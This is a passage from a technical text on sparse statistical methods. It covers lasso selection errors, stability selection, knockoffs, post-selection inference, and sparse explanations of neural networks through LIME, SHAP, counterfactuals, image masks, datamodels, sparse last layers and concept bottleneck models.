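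When two variables are nearly but not exactly identical, the lasso solution is normally unique, but chance may decide which of them it contains. Suppose one variable has a true coefficient of 1, another has no effect but has a correlation of 0.99 with the first, and the noise has the same variance as the variables. With 100 observations, the wrong variable enters the lasso path first in about 24% of samples. With 1,000 observations, this falls to about 1%. The irrepresentable condition holds at both sample sizes, with a total of 0.99, but it guarantees the right selection only as the number of observations grows. An analyst who sees only the variables selected from one sample can't tell whether another variable was nearly chosen instead.

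### False discoveries among independent variables

Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015), in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, show that the lasso selects irrelevant variables even when all the variables are independent and the effects are strong. They simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent, normally distributed variables, of which 200 had a coefficient of 4 and the other 800 had a coefficient of 0. The noise had a standard deviation of 1. This problem is easy for least squares, whose 200 largest coefficients belong to the 200 relevant variables with a probability of practically 1.

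In all 100 repetitions, the lasso selected its first noise variable before it had selected 44% of the 200 relevant variables. On average, it had selected about 32 of them by then. By the time it had selected all 200, it had also selected at least 22 noise variables, and 54 in one repetition. On average, 15% of the selected variables were noise at that point.

The cause is again shrinkage. When λ is large enough to keep most variables out, it also shrinks the coefficients of those already in, so part of each real effect stays in the residuals. With hundreds of relevant variables, these leftovers together behave like extra noise, and some irrelevant variables correlate with it by chance. The irrepresentable condition gives a rough estimate of how many. Its total is zero for truly independent variables, but in a sample of this size it varies around zero for each noise variable, with a standard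 deviation of about 0.5. About 35 of the 800 noise variables should therefore have a total above 1 in absolute value, which matches the average error rate in the simulation.

Su and colleagues also prove a general limit. They assume independent normal variables, with the ratio of observations to variables and the share of relevant variables both fixed as the problem grows. Under these assumptions, a curve gives the lowest possible proportion of false discoveries for each proportion of relevant variables found. No choice of λ does better, even one made after seeing the data, and the curve is the same when the data contain no noise. In some problems the lasso cannot find all the relevant variables at any λ. With 0.3 observations per variable and 15% of the variables relevant, it can find at most about 68% of the relevant ones.

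These results are compatible with theorems that guarantee perfect recovery, because those theorems assume that the share of relevant variables falls towards zero as the problem grows. In simulations with 1,000 observations, 1,000 variables and very strong effects, the lasso found every relevant variable before any noise variable when only a few variables were relevant. But sparsity alone is not always enough for perfect recovery. With 250 observations, 1,000 variables and only 18 strong effects, an average of 13.4% of the selected variables were noise variables by the time the lasso had found all 18 relevant ones.

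Su and colleagues prove that penalising the number of non-zero coefficients can separate the relevant variables from the rest almost perfectly if the effects are equal and strong enough, so the lasso fails even though the data contain enough information to tell them apart. They mention earlier advice to use the lasso to cut thousands of candidates to a manageable number and another method to choose the final model. Zhao and Yu had some success with this approach, running best subset selection on the variables that the lasso had kept.

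### Resampling the data

With real data nobody knows the true support, but an analyst can use the bootstrap, which resamples the data, to see how much the selection changes. When Tibshirani did this with the prostate data, the 90% intervals excluded zero for only two of the three variables the lasso had selected. These intervals understate the uncertainty because he kept the coefficient budget chosen on the original data. The standard errors grew when he chose it again for each sample. He also resampled only the residuals of a least-squares fit, so the intervals do not reflect how the variables would vary in another group of patients. Prostate weight, the third variable, may still be relevant even though its interval includes zero, because the penalty pulls every bootstrap coefficient towards zero.

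Stability selection turns resampling into a rule for choosing variables. Meinshausen and Bühlmann run the lasso on about 100 random halves of the data, over a range of λ, and record how often each variable gets a non-zero coefficient. They keep the variables whose selection frequency reaches a threshold π at some λ in the range. If V is the number of irrelevant variables kept, p the number of candidates, and q the average number that the lasso selects on half the data over the whole range of λ, then on average

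V ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

for π above one-half. With 4,088 genes and a threshold of 0.9, an analyst who limits q to 57 can expect at most one false selection.

On the shuffled gene data, the first four genes to stand out under stability selection were among the six real ones. This test is easier than most practical problems because shuffling broke the correlations between the irrelevant genes and the real ones, and strong correlations of that kind can violate the irrepresentable condition.

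The bound also depends on a strong assumption called exchangeability, which implies that the lasso is equally likely to select any of the irrelevant variables. In the example with x₃, the lasso wrongly selects x₃ from nearly every half of a large data set, because the error comes from the correlations and not from sampling noise. If there were other irrelevant variables, independent of x₁ and x₂, the lasso would select them much less often, and the assumption would fail.

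*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) removes the assumption by instead bounding the number of variables kept that the lasso would rarely select from half the data. The method runs the lasso on pairs of non-overlapping halves of the data. Suppose the lasso selects 50 of 1,000 variables on average from each half, so the average selection probability is 5%. With a threshold of 0.6, the method keeps, on average, at most a quarter as many variables with selection probabilities below 5% as the lasso selects from one half. This guarantee holds for any data-generating process with independent observations, but it does not cover an irrelevant variable that the lasso selects often, such as x₃.

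Meinshausen and Bühlmann address this problem with the randomised lasso, which gives each variable a randomly increased penalty in each run. Suppose each of x₁, x₂ and x₃ has its penalty tripled with probability one-half. When λ is small and there are plenty of data, x₁ and x₂ enter in every run, but x₃ enters in only 62.5% of them, so a threshold of 0.9 removes it. They prove that this method finds the true support without the irrepresentable condition, provided the effects are large enough and no small set of variables is too close to being linearly dependent. On the shuffled gene data, the randomised lasso ranked all six real genes ahead of every shuffled one.

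Near-duplicate variables cause the opposite error. If two variables carry the same information and the lasso picks each in about half the runs, neither reaches the threshold, and stability selection drops both. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention that an analyst can instead record how often the lasso selects at least one variable from a group. This would show that the information matters, but not which variable carries it.

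### Knockoffs

Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, control the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of selections that are false. They construct an artificial copy of each variable, called a knockoff, without using the outcome. Each knockoff has the same correlations with the other variables as its original, but differs from the original as much as those correlations allow. The analyst runs the lasso on the originals and knockoffs together and records which member of each pair enters the model first, and at what λ.

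An irrelevant variable is as likely to enter after its knockoff as before it. The number of knockoffs that win their pairs at or above some λ therefore estimates the number of irrelevant originals that win there. To keep the false discovery rate at 10%, the analyst lowers the cut-off on λ as far as possible while

(1 + knockoffs that win) / (originals that win)

stays at or below 0.1, and selects the originals that win. With 50 winning originals and four winning knockoffs the ratio is exactly 0.1, so the analyst can keep all 50.

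Knockoffs handle the problem of x₃ well because a knockoff of x₃ has the same correlations with x₁ and x₂, so shrinkage draws both x₃ and its knockoff into the model equally strongly. The guarantee holds for any correlations and any coefficients, as long as the outcome follows a linear equation with normal noise, no variable is an exact combination of the others, and there are more observations than variables. *Panning for Gold* (2016) extends the method to high-dimensional data and applies it to a study of Crohn's disease. That version requires knowing the joint distribution of the variables, and the paper simulates what happens when the analyst gets it wrong.

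Strong correlation between variables reduces the power of knockoffs but not their validity. If two variables correlate at 0.99 and the analyst treats them alike, each must correlate with its own knockoff at 0.98 or more, so a variable with a real effect is unlikely to stand out clearly from its knockoff. Because of the 1 in the rule's numerator, a 10% target also means that the method selects either at least ten variables or none, which is awkward for anyone who wants a short explanation. Barber and Candès offer a version without the 1, but it controls only a slightly weaker quantity, which is close to the false discovery rate when there are many selections. The guarantee also applies only to the average over repeated experiments, so the error in any one list can be higher.

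### Testing the selected variables

Some analysts select variables with the lasso, refit the model by least squares, and report the usual p-values. These p-values are too small, because the analysts use the same data to pick the variables and to test them. For example, if a variable has no effect and the lasso selects it whenever its estimate is at least 1.5 standard errors from zero, the lasso will select it in 13.4% of samples. A standard 5% test rejects "no effect" when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so it wrongly rejects in 37% of the samples in which the lasso selects the variable.

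Post-selection inference corrects for this by comparing the estimate only with other estimates that would also have led to selection. In this example, the cut-off for a 5% test rises from 1.96 to 2.71 standard errors. The calculation is more complicated with many correlated variables, because whether the lasso selects one variable depends on all the others. A simpler option is to select variables on one half of the data and test them on the other, though this leaves a smaller sample for each step.

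Both approaches give valid tests of the coefficients in the selected model, which may differ from those in the true equation. Su and colleagues chose independent variables for their study partly because false discoveries are hard to define when variables are correlated. In Zhao and Yu's example with coefficients 2 and 3, a high λ selects x₃ alone. The best equation that uses only x₃ gives it a coefficient of 3.33, so a valid test would reject zero with enough data. This result would correctly show that x₃ predicts the outcome, but it would be wrong to conclude that x₃ belongs in the true equation.

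### Recent proposals for correlated variables

Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, argue that stability selection leaves the problem of split selections unsolved and that the random penalties of the randomised lasso may add variability. They instead set the penalties from a preliminary ranking of the variables by predictive power, adjusted for correlation. The variable with rank r gets a penalty of λ(1 − 1/r), so the first variable has no penalty, the second has half the usual penalty, and the tenth has 90% of it. This favours the same member of a correlated group each time, as long as the ranking is stable.

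The adjustment for correlation is essential. In the example with coefficients 2 and 3, x₃ has the highest individual correlation with the outcome, so ranking by individual correlations would put it first and exempt it from the penalty. Nouraie and colleagues' method requires each relevant variable to rank above the irrelevant ones that correlate with it, and they acknowledge that accuracy depends on the ranking. If the ranking puts an irrelevant variable first, the method will almost certainly keep it, and may do so consistently.

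Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Accept-Reject Lasso*, focus more on useful variables that the lasso drops. They distinguish variables that are truly interchangeable, where one is enough, from variables that correlate only because of how the data were collected. Their method first runs the lasso on all the data and finds groups of strongly correlated variables, with a default correlation threshold of 0.8. It then divides the observations into clusters and runs the lasso on each. If the lasso often selects several members of a group together within a cluster, the method adds them to the original selection.

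Liu and Zhang assume that a true correlation persists in every representative subset of the data, while a spurious one may disappear in some. But clustering can weaken a true correlation, because observations within a cluster resemble one another. If two normally distributed variables correlate at 0.9 and we split the data at the median of their sum, the correlation within each half is only about 0.75. The method also cannot remove a false variable such as x₃ from the initial lasso selection, because it only adds variables.

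### Selected variables and causes

Even the true support does not show what causes the outcome. Liu and Zhang describe two hospitals, one that treats mild cases and one that treats severe cases and prescribes a new drug more often. The drug has no effect in either. Suppose the hospitals are equally large. In the first, 2% of patients die and 20% take the drug. In the second, 20% die and 80% take the drug. In the pooled data, 16.4% of those who take the drug die, against 5.6% of the others. If the data do not record the hospital or the severity of the illness, the lasso will select the drug as a predictor of death, and more reliably as the sample grows. Stability selection and knockoffs would not prevent this, because the drug does help to predict death when severity is missing.

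The lasso can also select a variable that is an effect of the outcome. Tibshirani's model predicts the level of prostate-specific antigen from cancer volume and other variables. If an analyst reversed the regression to predict cancer volume, the lasso would probably select antigen level, although lowering a patient's antigen level would not shrink the cancer.

The lasso can also leave out causes. It may drop one because a correlated variable has taken its place, but a cause can be missing even from the true support. Suppose exercise prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure. In a model with both variables, the true coefficient of exercise is zero, so a method that recovers the support perfectly will leave exercise out. An analyst who wants the total effect of exercise has to exclude blood pressure from the candidate variables, which requires knowing how the two are related before fitting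 the model.

The lasso can still help choose which possible causes to test. In the vitamin B2 data, a selected gene might raise production, respond to it, or vary with another gene that does one or the other. To find out which, a biologist would have to change the gene's activity and measure how much of the vitamin the bacteria then produce.

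## How are single predictions of an opaque model explained with few terms?

When a bank's neural network rejects a loan application, the applicant wants to know which few facts decided it. A lasso model would have a short list of coefficients to check, but a neural network may have millions of weights. Analysts therefore often build a short explanation of the single decision after training. The explanation is sparse but the network is still dense, so analysts have to measure the explanation's faithfulness separately, by comparing it with the network's behaviour.

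### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a small linear model to an opaque one in the neighbourhood of a single input. To explain how a classifier judged a product review, LIME takes these steps:

1. Represent the review as a list of its words, each marked 1 if present and 0 if deleted.
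2. Make thousands of altered copies by deleting random words, varying how many.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives.
4. Weight each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original review and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Follow the lasso path on the weighted data until K words have been selected.
6. Refit those K words by least squares with the same weights, and report their coefficients.

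LIME deletes words from text and greys out patches of similar neighbouring pixels in images. In both cases it uses the lasso in place of an exact search for the best K terms, then refits the selected terms to remove the lasso's shrinkage of their coefficients.

The choice of σ can change which words appear. Suppose a review contains "not" and "bad", and the classifier gives it a 0.8 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.4 without "bad", 0.1 without "not", and 0.5 without either. If all four versions have equal weight, least squares gives "not" a coefficient of 0.3 and "bad" a coefficient of exactly zero, even though deleting "bad" from the review halves the probability. If the version without either word has zero weight, the coefficients are 0.7 and 0.4. The first explanation accounts for only 36% of the variance in the classifier's four outputs, so checking it against them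 would reveal its poor fit. Ribeiro and colleagues note that an analyst can estimate faithfulness this way on the sampled copies and show the user the result.

"Why Should I Trust You?" tested LIME on book and DVD reviews, using classifiers whose important words were known. These were logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review. With K set to 10 and 15,000 altered copies of each review, LIME recovered over 90% of the words that the classifiers used. A rival method that deletes the most influential words one at a time did much worse on decision trees, because deleting a single word often doesn't change a tree's prediction.

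This was an easy test because the classifiers were sparse. A ten-word explanation could include every word they used, but it could not do so for a classifier that uses hundreds. In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues included opaque models, such as a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. They marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and used each explanation to judge whether the prediction would change without those features. Judgements based on LIME's explanations matched the models' behaviour better than those based on three other methods.

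An incomplete explanation can still reveal a serious fault. One classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of the prediction for one post listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

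### Variation between explanations

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues consider it fairly robust to this noise because distant copies have low weight. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

The last few places on the list are the most likely to change between runs. Suppose LIME makes 5,000 equally weighted copies, keeping each word with probability one-half, and the linear model's errors in predicting the classifier's output have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the tenth and eleventh most important words have coefficients of 0.052 and 0.050, their estimates are in the wrong order in about 31% of runs. With 50,000 copies, this falls to about 6%. Using more copies is practical when the classifier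 is fast, but Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network.

Using more copies does not make two explanations agree when they differ because of the analyst's choices. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, report that local models can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when there is only one variable. Different methods also disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes little sense to ask which method is correct before specifying which properties the explanation should have.

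### L1 selection in Kernel SHAP

SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Kernel SHAP estimates these values with a weighted linear regression on samples in which some features keep their values and others take reference values. Sarpong and Commey discuss properties including completeness, which requires the attributions to sum to the prediction minus the baseline, and sensitivity, which requires a feature that changes the prediction to have a non-zero attribution.

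The SHAP software has an optional L1 step that preserves completeness but can violate sensitivity. It runs a lasso on the samples and sets the attribution of every unselected feature to zero. It then refits the selected features without the penalty, still requiring their attributions to sum to the full difference between the prediction and the baseline.

Suppose three features add 5, 3 and 0.5 to a prediction, with no interactions, so those are their Shapley values. If the lasso drops the third, the refit gives the others 5.25 and 3.25, because in an additive model it divides the dropped total equally among the features it keeps. The distortion can be large when the lasso drops many small effects. If forty features that add 0.1 each replaced the third, and the lasso dropped them all, the two large attributions would become 7 and 5. The total would still be right, so a correct total is not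 evidence that the individual attributions are correct. The default setting has differed between versions of the software, so a user who finds zeros in a SHAP explanation should check whether the lasso produced them.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. To find one, Wachter and colleagues search for an altered input x′ that minimises

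λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, y′ the desired output and d the distance from the original input x. Here λ multiplies the prediction error, so they raise it until the output is close enough to y′. Their distance is an L1 penalty on the change:

d(x, x′) = sum over variables of |x − x′| / MAD

MAD is the variable's median absolute deviation, the median distance between people's values and the median value. Dividing a change by the MAD gives it a smaller penalty if the variable differs widely between people, and a few extreme values hardly affect the MAD. When more than half of people have the same value for a yes-or-no variable, its MAD is zero, so the formula needs a special rule.

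Minimising the L1 distance from the original input changes few variables, just as an L1 penalty on coefficients keeps few variables in a model. Suppose a score is 2a + b, where a and b are on a common scale, and an applicant needs ten more points. The smallest sufficient change by L1 distance raises a by 5 and leaves b alone, while the smallest by L2 distance raises a by 4 and b by 2.

Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on an entrance exam. They then looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. For one white student with a slightly above-average prediction, different distances gave these results:

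| Distance | Earlier grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 3.1 | 39.0 |
| L2, unscaled | 1.5 | 38.4 |
| L2, scaled | 3.0 | 34.0 |
| L1, scaled by MAD | 3.1 | 34.0 |

The scaling made the largest difference because it stopped the search from changing grades by implausible amounts. L1 removed the small change in grades that remained. The search also gave race meaningless values such as −0.4, so Wachter and colleagues ran it with race fixed at each of its two permitted values and kept the closer result.

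In Wachter and colleagues' example, the counterfactuals for both Black students changed race to white as well as altering the exam score, which shows that the network's predictions depend on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students, from the same network, left race unchanged. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that an unchanged variable may still have influenced the decision.

Anyone with access to the model can verify a counterfactual by running the model on x′. This check shows what the model does at that point, but many other changes might work equally well, and the search can find different ones from different starting values. The check also does not show what would happen in the world. In a diabetes example, one woman's counterfactual was a 2-hour serum insulin level of 154.3, which would give her a risk score of 0.51. The search treats the variables as independent,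 so the result does not show how her other measurements, or her health, would change if her insulin changed.

### Image masks

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest part of an image whose removal stops a network from recognising the object. They give each pixel a mask value m between 0, for fully deleted, and 1, for untouched. Deleting a pixel means blurring it, replacing it with a constant colour or replacing it with noise. They then minimise

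score for the object's class + λ × sum of (1 − m)

The second term is an L1 penalty on the amount deleted. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that this penalty replaces an L0 penalty.

This objective can produce a mask that deletes no evidence for the object. Neural networks can respond unpredictably to images unlike their usual inputs, and a search over thousands of mask values can find such images. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the network recognised a maypole in the original photograph. The mask left the pole in place but added sharp artefacts to the sky, and the network no longer recognised the pole. This shows that the pattern disrupts the network, but not what the network used to recognise the pole in the original photograph.

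The L1 penalty does not prevent this because it does not depend on how the deleted pixels are arranged. Deleting 100 pixels adds a penalty of 100λ whether they form a square or a fine pattern of dots. Fong and Vedaldi therefore add a smoothness term, total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring mask values. Their version cubes each difference. A fully deleted 10 × 10 square has 40 jumps of size 1 along its edge, so its smoothness penalty is 40 units. A hundred isolated pixels have 400 such jumps, so their penalty is 400. Spreading a jump over ten steps of 0.1 cuts its penalty from 1 to 0.01, so the term also favours soft edges.

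Fong and Vedaldi also optimised a coarse 28 × 28 mask and enlarged it, which rules out most fine patterns, and shifted the image randomly by a few pixels during the search so that the mask could not depend on exact alignment. Together with the smoothness term, these changes make artefacts harder to exploit, but they also build in the assumption that the evidence lies in sizeable, connected regions. The method did poorly on very small objects, which they attribute to the L1 and smoothness terms. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) adds that users have to balance several settings to get a useful mask.

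To check for remaining artefacts, Fong and Vedaldi smoothed their masks further, turned them into simple black-and-white shapes, and applied them to 5,000 images. The class scores fell quickly whether they deleted the regions with blur, noise or a constant colour, which is good evidence that the masks did not depend on details of the original blur. They also tested a mask that highlighted a spoon in an image labelled "chocolate sauce". Covering the spoon lowered the score more than covering the jar of sauce, so the surprising explanation was faithful. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the network had learned the association because its training images for that class contained more spoons than jars.

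### Explaining a prediction by its training data

The terms of an explanation can also be training examples. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) asked how a network's output on one target image depends on which images were in its training set. For their main data set, CIFAR-10, they trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 small training photographs. They recorded each network's margin on the target image, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class.

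They then fitted a lasso for each target image, with 50,000 yes-or-no variables recording whether each training photograph was included. The lasso predicts the margin by adding up the coefficients of the included photographs. The L1 penalty reflects an expectation that a prediction does not depend on every training example. The penalty also improved accuracy, as a fit from all 300,000 networks with λ at zero predicted new outcomes worse than a fit from 10,000 networks with the best λ.

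On new random halves of the data, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. Ilyas and colleagues averaged each actual margin over 100 networks trained on the same half, because random choices during training also affect the result. The correlation would be lower for individual networks. The reported figure also pools 10,000 test images, some much easier than others, although the strong linear relation also held within individual images. The explanation describes what a training procedure produces on average, so it may be wrong about any particular network.

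A lasso that fits well on random halves may not predict the effect of removing a few chosen photographs from the full set. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by retraining networks without between 10 and 1,280 chosen photographs, and the predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.96. They also used the coefficients to find small sets whose removal would make networks misclassify a given image. For 20% of 300 test images, removing fewer than 40 photographs was enough. The best alternative method needed to remove more than 600 to reach 20%.

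These retraining tests support datamodels much more strongly than a good fit alone would, because they measure what happens when someone acts on the explanation. However, estimating datamodels takes a lot of computation. Ilyas and colleagues trained about four million networks, including those for other subset sizes and a second data set of satellite images. *DsDm* (2024), a later paper on selecting training data, also describes this way of estimating datamodels as computationally demanding because of the training runs it requires.

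### Sparse decisions from dense models

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* that people subject to a decision care about how many factors decided their own case, rather than how many the model uses overall. They measure this with the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV), which compares a person with a reference, such as someone with average or typical values. SEV is an L0 measure, unlike the L1 distance that Wachter and colleagues use.

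SEV has two versions. SEV-minus is the smallest number of the person's features that must change to the reference values to reverse the decision. SEV-plus is the smallest number of the reference's features that must change to the person's values to produce the decision. In one example, a model rates an applicant as high risk. The applicant rents, wants a loan of more than $10,000 and left education after high school. The reference has a mortgage, a loan of $5,000 to $10,000 and a bachelor's degree. Giving the reference the larger loan is enough to make it high risk, so SEV-plus is 1. Reducing the applicant's loan does not make them low risk unless their housing or education also changes, so SEV-minus is 2.

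A search can find these values exactly by trying each change alone, then every pair, and so on. With 20 features, there are only 1,350 combinations of up to three changes. The search runs the original model on each combination, so unlike LIME, it needs no surrogate model.

On a German credit data set with 20 features, the average SEV-minus was 1.29 for logistic regression with an L1 penalty, 1.74 with an L2 penalty, and 1.58 for both a neural network and boosted decision trees. The average SEV-plus was between 1.00 and 1.10 for all four. On an income data set, Sun and colleagues trained logistic regressions to lower SEV-plus. These reached the minimum average of 1.00 with no zero coefficients, while the L1 model had 88% zeros and an average of 1.95. The results support the claim that a dense model can have sparse explanations, though not on every data set, since SEV-minus averaged about 4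 for boosted trees on a home-loan data set.

A decision can have a low SEV even when many features contributed to it. Suppose a model has 20 yes-or-no features and rates anyone with more than ten of them as high risk. The reference has none. For a person with eleven, removing any one reverses the decision, so SEV-minus is 1. But all eleven contributed equally, and each provides an equally short explanation. SEV-plus is 11, which gives a better idea of how much evidence the decision needed.

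The sparse explanation value (SEV) also depends on the reference. In *Improving Decision Sparsity*, Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) give the example of a 21-year-old whose loan application would succeed if their credit history were 15 years long instead of three. This explanation has one term and is true of the model, but it describes someone who has had credit since the age of six. Sun and colleagues note that SEV tends to be smaller when the reference is further from the applicant, so they look for closer references and for explanations that resemble real members of the other class.

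Someone who issues explanations can also exclude features from them that an applicant cannot change, such as age and sex. When Sun, Chen and colleagues did this for a model that predicts reoffending, about 34% of the predictions they tried to explain had no explanation left. Retraining the model reduced this to about 3% but lowered accuracy from 68% to 65%. They acknowledge that such restrictions may hide bias, since a model can rely on age even when none of its explanations mention it.

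## How is an image classifier made readable with few features or concepts?

*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) makes part of the network sparse, so that one short list of features per class applies to every image. Methods such as LIME need a separate explanation for each image.

### A sparse last layer

Most image classifiers end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these features. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 2,048 features. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on it has about two million weights.

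Wong and colleagues keep the network's features and refit only the last layer, using an elastic net to set most of its weights to zero. Their solver can fit this layer for ImageNet across a whole range of penalty strengths within hours on one graphics processor. About 20 of the 2,048 features per class were enough for an accurate model. The sparse layer they studied further was 72.24% accurate, compared with 74.03% for the dense layer.

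An analyst could also skip the refitting and simply read the largest weights of the dense layer. To test this shortcut, Wong and colleagues deleted every weight except the largest five or ten for each class and measured accuracy again:

| Task | Weights kept per class | Dense layer, all weights | Dense layer, largest only | Sparse layer, all weights | Sparse layer, largest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
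| ImageNet | 10 | 74.03% | 58.46% | 72.24% | 69.78% |
| Ten types of scene | 10 | 83.30% | 83.60% | 77.40% | 77.40% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 5 | 91.51% | 53.10% | 90.37% | 90.37% |
| Toxic comments | 5 | 83.33% | 55.35% | 82.47% | 82.33% |

On film reviews, the dense layer does little better than guessing when it keeps only its five largest weights, but still reaches 91.28% accuracy without them. This is presumably because many features carry the same information. Keeping only the largest weights does work for the ten types of scene, where the sparse layer is about six points less accurate than the dense one.

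Ten features per class were too few for another ImageNet network, which was trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its images. Accuracy with its sparse layer fell from 59.99% to 45.82% when only the ten largest weights per class were kept. This is a drawback because people tend to find the features of such networks easier to interpret.

### Predicting the model from its features

The features have no names, so people have to work out what each one responds to. Wong and colleagues generated artificial images that strongly activate a feature, and used LIME to find the image patches or words that matter most to it. They then tested whether workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, could predict a model's behaviour from such visualisations.

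Each task showed a worker five randomly chosen features that the last layer uses for one class, their weights, and three photographs. The worker did not know the class and picked the photograph that seemed to match it best. An answer was correct if the model gave that photograph the highest probability of belonging to the class. Over 1,000 tasks, workers were correct 63.02% (±3.02 points) of the time for the sparse layer and 35.61% (±3.09 points) for the dense layer. Random guessing would give 33.33%.

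The result held whether or not the correct photograph belonged to the class, which suggests that workers were following the model's features and not just recognising an object. But some of the difference probably comes from how much of each layer the workers saw. Five features are about a quarter of the features a sparse layer uses for a class, but only 0.2% of the 2,048 in the dense layer. Even with the sparse layer, workers chose wrongly in over a third of the tasks, although they had only three options.

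### Finding faults

Sparse layers also helped Wong and colleagues find a bias in a text classifier. A version of the language model BERT that detects toxic comments treated mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity, and other researchers had trained a successor to correct this. When Wong and colleagues gave the successor a sparse last layer, identity words made up 43% of the word clouds for features that lowered the toxicity score, so the correction had apparently reversed the bias.

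To confirm this, they added the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse model had classified correctly. The sparse model then classified 74.4% of them as non-toxic. They repeated the test with the original dense layer, which matters because a refitted model may have faults that the original lacks. The dense layer classified 62.2% of the same comments as non-toxic, so it had the bias too, but the bias was harder to see in its features.

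In the sparse ImageNet model, setting just one feature to zero corrected over 30% of the errors. Workers who weren't shown the true or predicted label judged that the main feature behind the wrong prediction was present in about 71% of misclassified images, compared with 17% for a random feature.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model avoids the problem of unnamed features. It first scores named concepts, such as "yellow feet" for a bird, and then predicts the class from these scores. Early versions needed people to label the concepts in the training images. Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, replace these labels with the judgements of CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors, called embeddings. CLIP's training gives an image and its caption similar embeddings. The method has four steps:

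1. Ask the language model GPT-3 for the important features of each class, the things often seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. Remove phrases that are long, nearly the same as a class name or another phrase, or absent from the training images.
2. Run the training images through the original network and record its features. Record also how closely CLIP matches each image to each concept.
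3. For each concept, learn a weighted sum of the features whose values across the images follow CLIP's scores. Remove the concepts for which this works poorly.
4. Fit a sparse linear layer from the concept scores to the classes with an elastic net, leaving 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

The concept model for ImageNet has 4,505 concepts and reaches 71.95% accuracy, compared with 76.13% for the original network and 74.35% for a sparse layer fitted directly to the network's features. On Places365, a dataset of scene images, the concept model reaches 43.68%, compared with 38.46% for a sparse layer on the original features.

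The concept model can do better because each concept score is a dense mixture of the network's features, so about 30 non-zero weights in the last layer can use all 2,048 features. The explanation is short only if we count concepts rather than features, and its value depends on whether the scores measure the concepts they are named after. Some scores can't, because GPT-3 also proposed concepts that no photograph shows, such as "loud music".

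### Leakage and random concepts

Information leakage occurs when a concept score carries information that the concept's name does not cover. A concept may be either present or absent, but its score is a continuous number, so it can encode more than that. For example, the score for "red wings" might be slightly higher for one red-winged species than for another, and the last layer could use this difference to tell them apart. Someone reading the explanation would conclude that wing colour had determined the classification.

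Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove that a model can be accurate even if its concepts are meaningless. Suppose a network has d features, and each of k concept scores is a sum of these features with random, normally distributed weights. Take any linear classifier that works directly on the features with weights w, and approximate its output as well as possible with a linear layer on the concept scores. If k is less than d, the expected squared error is at most

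v × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖²

where v is the largest variance of the features in any direction and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Once k reaches d, the error is zero.

If a classifier uses 512 uncorrelated features with variance 1 and its squared weights sum to 1, the expected error is 0.75 with 128 random concepts, 0.5 with 256 and zero with 512. The error reaches zero because 512 random mixtures of 512 features are almost certainly enough to work out every feature. The same happens with two features, z₁ and z₂. If the concept scores are c₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and c₂ = z₁ − z₂, then c₁ + c₂ = 3z₁, so a linear layer can recover z₁ exactly. Naming c₁ and c₂ after things unrelated to the images wouldn't change any prediction.

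The label-free ImageNet model has more than twice as many concepts as the network has features. With a dense last layer, it could probably match any linear classifier on those features, whatever its concepts were, so high accuracy would be poor evidence that the concepts are meaningful. This argument does not apply to a sparse last layer, which cannot combine all the concepts.

### Five concepts per class

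Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at the same Number of Effective Concepts (NEC), which is the number of non-zero weights in the last layer divided by the number of classes. With 200 bird species, an NEC of 5 allows 1,000 non-zero weights. To reach a target NEC, they gradually lower λ, pick the layer whose NEC is closest to the target and delete its smallest weights until the number is exact. Since NEC is an average, some classes use more than five concepts.

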